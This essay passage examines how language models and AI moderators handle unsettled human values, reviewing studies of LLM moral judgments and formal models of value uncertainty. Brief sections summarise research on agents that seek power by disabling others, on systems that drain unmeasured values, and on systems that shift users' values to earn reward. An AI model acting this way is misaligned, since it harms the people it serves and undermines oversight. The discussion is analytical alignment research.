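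Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models, training them further on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. None of the models had chosen the coin before. Afterwards they chose it often, but more than 60% of their coin flips fell on questions where the person had made a definite choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. This may still be better than guessing. If people had flipped the coin a fifth of the time, for example, a model that flipped at random would have put 80% of its flips on questions where the person had made a definite choice. The best fine-tuned model predicted 65.8% of the three-way choices correctly, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the data (64.4%), so perhaps nobody could have predicted much more from the patients' features.

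Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 680 ambiguous scenarios, such as deciding whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. They asked each question in six forms, ten times per form, and estimated how likely each model was to choose each action. Most models were highly uncertain, but the answers of seven, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, split about 80 to 20 on average. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave some of these models tendencies that carried over to cases with no clear answer. This wouldn't explain the result for Google's Flan-T5-XL, one of the seven, which its developers had trained only on academic tasks.

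Most models' uncertainty is weak evidence of moral sensitivity. A model may vary its answers because it can't follow the question, and the smallest models wavered even in the clear cases, such as whether a driver should slow down for a pedestrian.

Later models are more decisive. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) ran 302 of the same ambiguous scenarios on 22 models. For 19 of the models, the median probability of choosing the action that breaks a moral rule was below 50%, and newer releases from most developers tended to fall below 25%. The models could be keeping to the rule by default when in doubt, as a cautious person might, but a user who sees only the choice can't tell whether it reflects a default or a conviction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest models named in the paper, dates from 2025, and tests of this year's models could give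 different results.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that models' explanations were similarly rigid. The models used nearly the same style of moral reasoning across six quite different dilemmas, whereas people's reasoning varies with the case.

Researchers may also be causing models' decisiveness by demanding a choice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models disputes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the models had a list of verdicts, they almost always picked one that assigned or denied blame. When they had only the story, 21% of the replies gave no verdict, and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%. These shares are approximate, because a language model sorted the free replies into categories, and two people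 who checked a sample agreed only 66% of the time.

The premise that models commit where people hesitate should therefore be restricted to tasks that require a choice from a fixed list. The forum's moderator has such a task, because it must choose one of three actions and has no option for undecided cases. If a volunteer chatted with the same model about the herbal extract, it might well present both sides.

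A model may even show hesitation in its reasoning and then leave it out of its answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a language model to label the reasoning that three models wrote before answering, looking for places where a model rechecked its conclusion or considered another reading. On disputes where this happened under all three ways of asking, the verdicts agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 76% where it never happened. Rechecking is therefore a fair sign that a case is contested, but someone who reads only the verdict will miss it.

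### Where the missing weight comes from

A model that gives the same answer every time appears to have a view. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96% of the Reddit disputes. But when van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions from the user's message to the separate message developers use to set up a model, 39% of its verdicts changed. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the second test used 100 disputes chosen to balance the kinds of verdict, and so included more contested ones. Even so, moving an instruction should not change the verdict on who was at fault.

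The models' verdicts also depended on how a dispute was told. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about what the models' ordinary inconsistency would produce, but retelling a dispute from another point of view changed 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited disputes and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. However, the retold versions also came with a differently worded request for judgment, which may explain some of the effect.

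Models changed their verdicts most often where blame was unclear. Across all the edits, they abandoned 54% of their verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 9% of their verdicts that the other person was. In one dispute, a man had asked his girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted caffeinated tea, because caffeine makes her severely anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a change of verdict can be reasonable when an edit adds a cue like this one. His confidence might be some evidence about how he treats her, but it is a weak basis for deciding that he was at fault.

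Some of the models' choices in the kidney experiments were accidental. When the researchers removed the models' memory of earlier questions, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no consistent policy for choosing between young heavy drinkers and old light drinkers in equal health, and picked whoever appeared as "Patient A". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku had put light drinking ahead of youth, but they reversed these priorities when they had no memory of the earlier questions.

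Other models based their choices on one feature alone. Dickerson and colleagues compared eight kinds of patient in every possible pairing, and both DeepSeek models consistently favoured the younger patient. The 289 people who made the same comparisons also cared most about age, but they sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with cancer. A developer who tested the DeepSeek models only on patients of different ages would find that they agree with most people, but would not learn that the models never trade age against anything else.

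Developers supply weights too, often without saying so. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses 114,745 pairs of prompts built from Wikipedia's accounts of controversies. For one pair, the model has to explain in one reply why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and in the other why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. A language model then scored the agreement between the two replies from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 66 and GPT-5-chat scored 19. Refusals account for some of the gap, because the benchmark counts refusing both prompts as full agreement, and Opus 4.1 refused about 8% of prompts while GPT-5-chat refused almost none.

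A low score is not necessarily a fault, since someone who asks for the case for a position may only want to hear that case. But suppose a volunteer sincerely asks whether the forum should protect people from bad advice, and her wording suggests that it should. A low-scoring model will tend to give protection the weight her wording implied, which the forum hasn't chosen. A high-scoring model may stay neutral, but if it takes a side, the weight will probably come from its training, and the forum hasn't chosen that weight either.

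Sauter and Schirmer show how directly a developer can set such weights. They made small edits to their scenarios, such as replacing strangers with family, describing someone's suffering vividly, or spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it, and those that had followed the rules most strictly shifted about as much as the rest. The researchers then measured the average change that these edits made to the activations of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. By adding or subtracting multiples of that change while the model ran, they could make it more or less sensitive to the edits. Family ties and suffering, unlike the location of an instruction, are plausible moral reasons, so a community might want them to count, but if it hasn't decided how much, whoever adjusts the model will decide.

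People are susceptible to these effects too. In a survey of 132 people, Sauter and Schirmer found shifts of 8 to 12 points from the same kinds of addition, and the students in the pricing experiments let their social security numbers influence what they would pay. Volunteers moderating by hand would also have filled in missing weights by accident. But ten volunteers will fill them in differently on different evenings, and some of those differences will cancel out or start an argument, while a single moderator can apply the same accidental weights to every post.

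### What a wrong weight costs

Suppose the volunteers score each of the moderator's actions from 0 to 100 on how well it serves each value. The moderator combines the two scores using a value weight $w$ on openness, which leaves $1 - w$ for protection:

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{openness} + (1 - w) \times \text{protection}$$

| Action | Openness | Protection | Score if $w = 0.6$ | Score if $w = 0.35$ |
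|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 100 | 20 | 68 | 48 |
| Add a note | 70 | 60 | 66 | 63.5 |
| Remove | 10 | 90 | 42 | 62 |

A survey gives an average weight of 0.6, so the moderator leaves up every post like the one about the herbal extract. The members keep discussing the question, hear from some newcomers who stopped their medication, and eventually settle on 0.35. At that weight, leaving a post up scores 48, while adding a note would have scored 63.5.

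The moderator's original choice to leave the post up is best only if $w$ is above 4/7, or about 0.57, which is very close to the 0.6 it used. If a differently worded survey had given 0.55, adding a note would have scored higher, by 65.5 to 64. The possible mistakes also differ greatly in size. Adding notes when the members settle on 0.6 loses 2 points a post, while leaving posts up when they settle on 0.35 loses 15.5. A moderator that treated 0.6 as certain would have no reason to consider this difference.

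The loss is sometimes smaller. If the members had settled on 0.55, leaving the post up would have lost them only 1.5 points. People often find a choice difficult because the options are close, and then choosing the wrong one matters little. The premise is most convincing when the weight could end up far from the first estimate, or when a small loss recurs over thousands of posts.

A deeper objection is that if commitments create reasons, as Chang holds, a commitment the members make in June can't show that the moderator was wrong in March. This seems right, and it means the 15.5 points don't measure an error the moderator could have avoided by studying the members more closely. But no weight was correct in March, including 0.6. The moderator's policy also limits what the members can do once they decide. They can add notes to old posts in June, but they can't reach everyone who read those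 posts and stopped taking their pills.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that some sets of principles do not fit into any complete ranking. One example comes from Derek Parfit's work in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. It begins with a small population in which everybody thrives. Making them all slightly better off and adding a great many people whose lives are just worth living hardly seems to make things worse. Many would call it at least as good to then spread welfare equally, at a level a little above that of the added people, since this removes the inequality and helps the worst off. Yet the result is a huge population with lives barely worth living, which many people think is worse than the original one.

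These three judgments form a cycle, so any complete ranking must violate at least one of them. A system that is certain of its ranking violates that judgment every time. A system that is unsure can spread the risk. If a cycle contains $n$ judgments and $p_i$ is the probability that the correct ranking violates judgment $i$, then

$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n \geq 1$$

because every ranking violates at least one. The largest of these probabilities therefore can't be lower than $1/n$, which is the bound that Eckersley derives. With three judgments, the system could give each a one-in-three chance of being the one to abandon. It would still violate one judgment each time it followed a complete ranking, so doubt doesn't reduce the number of violations. But if it varied its choices accordingly, the same principle would not lose every time.

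Eckersley also suspects that certainty encourages a system to seek power. An agent with a fixed, open-ended goal can expect others to get in its way, so it may gain by disabling them. He conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their objectives will do this in almost all cases, and that those that are uncertain will do it only if the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, and the second looks doubtful. Money and computing power are useful for most goals, so an agent that is unsure of its goal may still want to take them from others to keep its options open.

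People can also be falsely certain about which values belong in the score. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a system whose objective includes only some of the features of the world that a person cares about. Because resources are limited, the system can eventually increase the included features only by taking resources from the others, and it does so until the others are as low as they can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, the person ends up worse off than at the start.

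For example, the volunteers might leave false hope out of the scores because they have not decided whether sparing people from it is part of protection. A moderator with only three actions could do limited damage, but one that also chose which posts to promote might fill the front page with miracle recoveries, which score very well on openness and cause no measurable physical harm. The theorem describes a mathematical model with strong assumptions, including that the system keeps optimising and that the features compete for the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, as one remedy, that the person keep revising the objective while the system works. This would help the forum only if its members could still notice what was missing.

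### How a firm answer can hide its error

Members can check the moderator's policy against what they value, but the check is much weaker if the policy has changed what they value.

In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one life to save five and sometimes against it. They then showed 767 Americans one of these arguments alongside a dilemma of this kind. The participants' judgments tended to follow the argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80% said they would have given the same answer without the argument.

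ChatGPT could have argued either way, so chance partly determined its advice, but most participants regarded the resulting judgments as their own. The experiment measured only immediate effects. It also did not compare firm advice with hesitant advice, so it shows that a chatbot's advice influences people, but not that the the advice's certainty is responsible. A balanced answer might have influenced them too, perhaps by making them less sure of something they had good reason to believe.

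In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues studied the longer run with a mathematical model that drops the usual assumption of a fixed reward. In the model, a person's reward function can change, including through the system's actions. A system that maximises reward over time may then do well by satisfying people's values, or by moving people towards values that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment and found that each either allows influence that people would not want or makes the system too averse to risk. The result is theoretical and doesn't measure how often deployed systems change people's values.

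A forum's average can also move without anybody changing her mind. Suppose 60 of its 100 members put a weight of 0.8 on openness and the other 40 put a weight of 0.3, which gives the survey average of 0.6. The moderator leaves the risky posts up, and half of the 40 more protective members get fed up and quit. The next survey gives

$$\frac{60 \times 0.8 + 20 \times 0.3}{80} = 0.675$$

Leaving a post up now scores 74 and adding a note scores 66.75, so the lead has grown from 2 points to 7.25. A developer might think this confirms that the original policy was right, but the lead grew because the policy drove away the people who disagreed with it.

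The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a subtler process that he calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets that version take over her reasoning. For example, a person may buy a fitness tracker because she cares about her health and end up caring mainly about her step count. If the forum's volunteers see two scores beside every post, they might similarly argue about the scores and stop asking what protection includes. Nguyen uses philosophical argument and examples to show convincingly that value capture can happen and that people lose something when it does, but he doesn't measure how common it is. A simple target can also help someone who already knows what she wants but has trouble sticking to it.

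Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that something similar could happen to whole societies. Language models are trained on what people write, people absorb ideas from the models' output, and later models are trained on what those people write next. Qiu and colleagues argue that this loop could entrench existing beliefs and values, reduce the diversity of views, and lock in false beliefs. Their simulations with language models show that such a loop can reduce diversity under the assumptions they made. They also found that the diversity of ideas in records of real conversations with GPT models fell after new versions came out. This is weaker evidence of a cause, because a new version may also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for.

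Changing people's values is not always harmful. Teachers and friends do it, and a forum member might be grateful that the moderator's notes had made her think about frightened newcomers. A narrower premise is better: influence is harmful when it comes from giving a value a weight that nobody had good reason to accept, and when it removes the evidence that might have shown the weight was unjustified. Krügel's experiment supports the first part of that claim. The second part has not been tested directly. A test would need to follow a community for long enough to see whether a firm policy made its members less likely to question it.

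### The case against

People often want a verdict. Those who post on r/AmItheAsshole have asked for one and may have little use for a careful account of both sides. A moderator that sent every difficult post back to the forum's overstretched volunteers would also be of little help. Systems therefore have good reason to act while values are unsettled, but they can do so without false certainty. The moderator could add a note tonight, tell the author that the forum has not agreed on a policy, and keep a list of such posts for the volunteers to review. However, an author who hears that the rule is provisional may dispute it, and the volunteers will have to answer her.

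Hesitation can also favour one side. While the members deliberate, a moderator that does nothing leaves the post up, which is the same outcome a weight above 0.57 would produce. Members who like that outcome have little reason to hurry, and could keep the question open for years by asking for more discussion. Eckersley lists several options for an uncertain system, including doing nothing, asking for human supervision and choosing at random, and concedes that none is ideal. The argument against false certainty therefore doesn't justify always waiting. Whether to wait depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime and how likely the members are to reach a decision.

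The most serious worry is the opposite error, false doubt, which means treating a settled value as open. Suppose a member of a forum tells other diabetics to stop taking insulin. Nobody on the forum is unsure about this post, and a moderator that left it up while consulting them could get someone killed. False doubt can also mislead people about their own community. VAL-Bench includes school segregation in the nineteenth-century United States among its controversies. A system that presented the morality of racial segregation as an open question to avoid taking sides would misrepresent what most of its users have settled.

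Training a system to express more doubt is not enough to fix false certainty, because the system may express doubt in the wrong cases. Before fine-tuning, the models in the kidney study never chose to toss a coin. Afterwards they did, but mostly in cases where the person had decided. A hospital using such a model would sometimes toss a coin between two patients when its own staff had a clear view, and would still decide firmly in many cases where they were torn.

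How consistently people answer helps somewhat to tell the cases apart, but people can answer consistently out of habit and inconsistently because they are tired. A moderator that relies on this evidence will make both kinds of mistake, and which kind the forum should worry about more depends on the post. Someone may die if the moderator wrongly doubts the rule against telling people to stop insulin, whereas wrongly doubting a settled policy on ginger tea only gives the volunteers one more message to read.

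## How a system can represent unsettled values

A moderator can avoid both false certainty and false doubt only if it stores what the members have settled separately from what they have left open. A single value weight can't do this. Suppose that after some months of discussing openness and protection, none of the forum's members still defends an openness weight below 0.3 or above 0.7, but they have not ruled out anything in between. Given the volunteers' scores for the three actions, removing the herbal-extract post is best if the weight is below 1/3, adding a note is best between 1/3 and 4/7, and leaving the post up is best above 4/7. So each action is best at some weight that the members have not ruled out.

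The range from 0.3 to 0.7 is the forum's admissible set, the value weights it has not ruled out. A developer could attach probabilities to these weights, keep only the range, record how views differ across members, or treat indecision as an answer in its own right, but each format loses some information.

### Probabilities over weights

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, gives a general notation for the probabilistic approach. The utility of a course of events $\tau$ is $U(\tau; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for value parameters such as the weights an institution puts on its preferences, and a distribution $P(\theta)$ expresses uncertainty about them. On the forum, $\theta$ is just the openness weight $w$. Write $S_w(a)$ for the score of action $a$ at weight $w$, and $\bar{w}$ for the average weight under the distribution. The expected score is then

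$$\mathbb{E}[S_w(a)] = S_{\bar{w}}(a)$$

because each score changes in a straight line as $w$ changes.

A probability distribution over the weight can record that 0.6 is more likely than 0.35, and the moderator can revise it as answers come in. But a moderator that maximises the expected score uses only the average weight. If it spreads its probability evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, it acts as if it were certain of 0.5 and adds a note, which has an expected score of 65, compared with 60 for leaving the post up and 50 for removing it. It also adds a note if it puts half its probability on 0.3 and half on 0.7, although a note is not the best action at either weight. The spread still matters if the system avoids risk or is deciding whether to ask another question.

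Duffey therefore uses simulation to estimate the whole distribution of results, including the worst outcomes. Each run draws both a possible state of the world and a possible $\theta$. In the forum's case, a bad result might mean that the extract is poisonous or that the members care more about protection than expected, and the pooled results don't show which. A pharmacist could help with the first question but not the second, so a developer would do better to report the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

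It is also unclear what the probabilities are about. If the moderator is 70% confident that the extract is harmless, a laboratory test could show whether it is right, but there may be no fact about whether the openness weight is above 0.5. Moral realists could say that the probability concerns the correct weight, and those who appeal to an idealised self could say that it concerns the weight the members would give on reflection. But Wang describes ethics experts who agree, with full certainty, on which values matter and that no single set of precise weights is correct. A probability distribution over weights would misdescribe these experts because it would represent doubts they don't have.

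A developer could instead treat the probabilities as a forecast of the weight the members will eventually adopt. The probabilities would then have a clear meaning and be useful for planning. But on Chang's view, a forecast can't replace the members' own commitment. The moderator might also help make its forecast come true by applying the predicted policy until everyone is used to it.

Learning from answers can make matters worse. Suppose the developer keeps asking torn members to choose between the note and leaving the post up, and they pick each about half the time. Under the standard formula for fitting a reward model, an even split implies that the two actions score equally, which happens only at a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57. As more answers come in, the moderator will become almost certain of that weight, even though no member has chosen it.

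An even spread of probability is not a neutral starting point either, because its results depend on how the range is described, and nothing the members have decided favours one description over the other. If the developer spreads the probability evenly over $w$, there is a 68% chance that the note beats leaving the post up. But the members could also describe their range by how many points of protection one point of openness is worth, which is $w/(1-w)$ and runs from about 0.43 to 2.33. Spreading the probability evenly over that number lowers the chance to 47.5%.

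### Sets without probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in a 1986 book, also called *Hard Choices*, that people often must choose before they have balanced their values against each other. He denied that a person's values always have a single ranking, and held that a rational act need only be "admissible", not optimal.

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, explains why he doesn't represent such conflicts by probabilities. His example is two leaders, George and Tony, who have to agree on what to do about the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first, a phased withdrawal second and leaving at once last, and Tony ranks them the other way round. They agree on how good each outcome would be but not on how likely it is. If they want to deliberate without begging the question, each should treat the other's probabilities as permissible and suspend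 judgment between the two views. It may seem natural to express this by giving George's view a probability of $x$ and Tony's a probability of $1-x$. But the result is

$$x\,p_G + (1-x)\,p_T$$

which is itself a definite view about the war. Anyone who adopts it has stopped suspending judgment. Levi takes this argument from the statistician Leonard Savage and extends it to values, where it describes the forum's problem well, since averaging 0.3 and 0.7 gives a moderator that acts on 0.5. He also concludes that such judgments are neither true nor false. A realist about values would reject that conclusion, but could still accept that averaging two views is different from suspending judgment between them.

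The alternative is to keep the set of weights, $W$, and add nothing to it:

$$a \text{ is better than } b \iff S_w(a) > S_w(b) \text{ for every } w \in W$$

When $W$ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, none of the forum's three actions is better than another. Levi calls an option E-admissible if it is best under at least one permissible way of evaluating the options. All three actions meet that condition, so it doesn't settle how the moderator should choose among them.

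Which options are E-admissible can depend on whether the set of weights has gaps. Suppose the members had ruled out every weight except 0.3 and 0.7. Removal is best at 0.3 and leaving the post up is best at 0.7, so the note would not be E-admissible, although both camps rank it a close second. Levi avoids this by requiring every average of two permissible weights to be permissible too. The averages preserve every ranking on which the two camps agree, and he thinks people in conflict should keep an open mind about them. A compromise then qualifies if each side places it at least halfway up from its worst option to its best, as both camps do with the note, and fails if each side places it lower. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish, who also use E-admissibility, don't think that averages must always be permissible. Their objection makes sense for a divided forum, where both camps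 may regard 0.5 as a weight that nobody holds. It matters less if the members really have left the whole range open.

Decision theorists often use a simpler record called an incomplete preference, which lists the pairs in which one option is better and leaves the other pairs blank. This loses information that the set of weights keeps. Suppose the volunteers word the note so badly that it scores 50 on both values, and so at every weight. It beats removal at weights above 0.5 and beats leaving the post up at weights below 0.375. Neither option in either pair is better across the whole range, so an incomplete preference would leave both pairs blank. But at every weight, one of the other two options scores at least 55, so the bad note is never the best of the three. A developer who collected only two-way comparisons could easily keep it on the list.

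Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, try to recover some of the nuance that a bare set lacks. On their account, each admissible set of weights produces a permissible ranking of the options. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in all the permissible rankings, and two options are equally good if they tie in all of them. If the rankings disagree, the options are incommensurable, but this can be a matter of degree. For example, it is hard to compare Einstein and Bach as geniuses, a little easier to prefer Einstein to Chopin, easier still to prefer him to Schumann, and not hard at all to prefer him to Salieri. If nearly all the permissible rankings favour one option, Hájek and Rabinowicz call it "almost better".

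Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest thinking of the rankings as jurors in a person's head. The forum's range gives four jurors, because the order of the three actions changes at 1/3, at about 0.44 and at 4/7. Three of the four rank the note above leaving the post up, so the simplest measure Hájek and Rabinowicz offer gives 75%, compared with the 68% and 47.5% that came from spreading probability over the weights. A degree of commensurability therefore depends on what one counts, and a developer who reports one should say how it was calculated.

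Each option in a sequence can be almost better than the one before, even though the last is worse than the first on every permissible ranking. A moderator that kept moving to an almost better policy could therefore end up with one that every juror ranks below the original. Hájek and Rabinowicz use this property to explain Derek Parfit's puzzle about ever larger and less happy populations. *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024) calls the proposal a step forward but argues that it avoids Parfit's conclusion only by creating serious problems. That objection concerns population ethics, and it doesn't count much against using permissible rankings to describe a forum.

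### The spread across people

Sets and probabilities can describe one undecided person. A community might prefer a record of how its members differ. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proposes one as a response to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the data the reward model receives. Which camp a volunteer belongs to is an example. Where an ordinary reward model gives an output one score, the distributional version gives it a range of scores with probabilities attached. One way to write the idea is

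$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = P(u_1 > u_2), \quad u_1 \sim D(x, y_1), \quad u_2 \sim D(x, y_2)$$

where $D(x, y)$ is the distribution of scores for output $y$ given input $x$.

Suppose half the forum's members hold a weight of 0.3 and the other half hold 0.7. They score the actions as follows.

| Action | Score at 0.3 | Score at 0.7 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 44 | 76 | 60 | 16 |
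| Add a note | 63 | 67 | 65 | 2 |
| Remove | 66 | 34 | 50 | 16 |

An ordinary reward model that recovered the averages would score the note slightly higher than the other two actions. A distributional model could also show that the members disagree sharply about those two actions and hardly at all about the note. *Distributional Preference Learning* recommends this kind of model for detecting hidden context and for avoiding options that some people would rate very badly.

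But the separate distributions don't record who gave which scores. The members who rate removal highly are the ones who rate leaving the post up poorly. If a model draws the two scores independently, it will predict that leaving the post up beats removal 75% of the time, although the members split evenly. It could match the even split only by getting the scores wrong. The paper doesn't establish when the method estimates these distributions accurately.

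A developer also can't use a distribution of this kind to distinguish a forum whose members disagree with each other from one whose members are each unsure, unless she groups the repeated answers by member.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when developers leave disagreement in the training data. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity and four other dimensions. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters, who disagreed in roughly 85% of cases. They then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in five ways, and compared the results with the same models before this training.

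| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging, which also erases disagreement, did nearly as well. This suggests that the benefit came mostly from using everyone's ratings, not from preserving the conflicts between them. The training sets probably differed in size too, because keeping only unanimous cases discards most of the data. Lower toxicity, which another language model scored, also doesn't show that a model represents a divided public faithfully. Each trained model still has a single way of behaving, so it may not reflect the disagreement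 recorded in the ratings.

The choice of raters also affects the result. Men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic output. A distribution over people describes only those who took part, and they may not include the forum's newly diagnosed members.

### Letting people be undecided

None of these formats records when a member says she can't decide. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) first tested whether developers can ignore such answers. They gave two groups 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also flip a coin, and did so about 30% of the time.

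In the group that had to choose, 83% of the votes went to the more popular patient. In the other group, that patient's share was 89% if coin flips are discarded and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. Both differences from 83% were statistically significant. So neither dropping undecided answers nor splitting them evenly reproduces what people say when they have to choose, and a developer who uses either method is making an assumption about what indecision means.

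McElfresh and colleagues then wrote down five possible meanings. Each response has a score: $S_1$ for choosing patient $i$, $S_2$ for choosing patient $j$, and $S_0$ for staying undecided. The probability of response $r$ is

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{S_r}}{e^{S_0} + e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}$$

$u(i)$ is the overall value a person places on giving patient $i$ the kidney, $u_n(i)$ is the part that comes from feature $n$, and $\lambda$ is a threshold that differs from person to person. Swapping $i$ and $j$ in $S_1$ gives $S_2$. The last column shows the number of people, out of 106, for whom each model made the best predictions.

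| Model | A person is undecided when | $S_1$ | $S_0$ | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | the patients are close in value | $u(i) - u(j)$ | $\lambda$ | 29 |
| Max-δ | the patients are far apart in value | $u(i) - u(j)$ | $2\lvert u(i) - u(j)\rvert - \lambda$ | 11 |
| Min-U | neither patient has a high enough value | $u(i)$ | $\lambda$ | 8 |
| Max-U | both patients have a high value | $u(i)$ | $2\min\{u(i), u(j)\} - \lambda$ | 22 |
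| Dom | neither patient is better on every feature | $\min_n \big(u_n(i) - u_n(j)\big)$ | $\lambda$ | 0 |

In the Min-δ model with $\lambda = 1$, for example, someone who values the two patients equally has a 58% chance of staying undecided. If one patient is worth 2 more to her, the chance drops to 27%, and she picks that patient 72% of the time.

The 106 people came from a second study, in which each participant compared 40 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. The researchers left out 26 people who never flipped the coin, then fitted the models to half of each remaining person's answers and tested them on the other half. A small neural network was the best predictor for 30 people, but it did worse than random guessing for the typical participant, probably because 20 answers were too few to train it. The standard model without a special account of indecision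 was the best predictor for only five people.

These results are good evidence that people flip coins for different reasons, but weak evidence about what those reasons are. The models' predictions were close together. For the typical participant, Min-δ gave the actual answers an average probability of about 43%, compared with 41% for the standard model and 33% for guessing. In a second group of 132 people, who could not flip a coin, Min-δ and Max-δ predicted the typical person's choices equally well, although they give opposite explanations of indecision. Forced answers may not contain the information needed to tell these two models apart.

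The five models also don't represent hard choices well. McElfresh and colleagues link Min-δ to Chang's idea of parity, but a small difference in overall value is closer to a tie than to parity. Someone who faces a hard choice between the note and removal will still happily take a slightly better note over the original. Min-δ predicts that she will often be undecided between the two notes as well, because they are close in value. Dom, which concerns conflict between features, seems a more natural model of a hard choice, but it wasn't the best predictor for anyone.

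People's use of the coin may explain this. The researchers report that when two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. Nothing in that example favours the heavier drinker, so it involves no conflict between values. People may have thought one drink too trivial to decide who gets a kidney, or felt that both patients deserved an equal chance. A moderator that recorded every such answer as "undecided" would not distinguish these reasons from real uncertainty about values.

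All five models also assume that each person has an exact value for every patient and then applies some rule for staying undecided. The developer can therefore record when a member declines to choose, but not that she has left a range of weights open.

### Telling a hard choice from a tie

AI agents built as optimisers can't tell a hard choice from a tie or from ignorance, which Wang calls the "identification problem". Training a system on several principles at once doesn't help, because developers make the trade-offs during training and the reward is still a single score.

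A Pareto front, the list of options that Pareto optimisation returns, doesn't help either. All three of the forum's actions are on it, and they would stay on it if the members settled on an exact weight. Wang accepts that such a list is useful for removing bad options. In one project he cites, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers, identified those on the front and left the choice to policymakers.

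Entropy, a measure of how evenly a system spreads its probability over its possible choices, looks more promising. With two options it is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

which is 1 if the system gives each option a probability of 50%, and about 0.47 if the split is 10% to 90%. But an even split can come from a tie, from a hard choice, or from not knowing whether the extract is dangerous.

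As a remedy, Wang suggests an ensemble of reward models. Each gives the values slightly different weights, and together they cover the permissible trade-offs. If all the models score the same option highest, the system has a preference. If every model scores the options equally, the system is indifferent. If the models conflict, the system reports that the choice is hard. The idea adapts the jurors of Hájek and Rabinowicz, replacing a majority vote with unanimity.

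| Choice | Single score | Pareto front | Entropy | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally clear wordings of the note | Equal | Both on it | High | All models score them equal |
| Note or leave up, with every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 permissible | Depends on the weight the developer picked | Both on it | High, if members' answers split | Models conflict |
| Note or leave up, when members have settled a weight the developer doesn't know | Depends on the developer's guess | Both on it | High, if the system is unsure | Models conflict, if they cover every possible weight |
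| Remove or leave up a post telling diabetics to stop insulin | Removal higher | Both on it | Low | All models favour removal |

Suppose the forum's ensemble has five models with openness weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The first ranks removal first, the next two the note, and the last two leaving the post up, so the ensemble flags a hard choice. The volunteers then find a way to make leaving the post up slightly safer, which raises its protection score from 20 to 22. All five models score the improved version above the original, but each model's top option stays the same. The openness weight above which leaving the post up outscores the note falls only from about 0.571 to 0.559. The ensemble therefore passes the small improvement test, which a tie would fail.

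The ensemble is untested. Wang presents it as a conceptual exploration and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. It would also need careful construction. His minimal version has two reward models, but with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, one would favour removing the post and the other would favour leaving it up, so neither would rank the note first. Separately trained models may also disagree because of chance differences in training that have nothing to do with what the members find permissible. And if none of the models accounts for false hope, they may all favour a policy that the members would reject.

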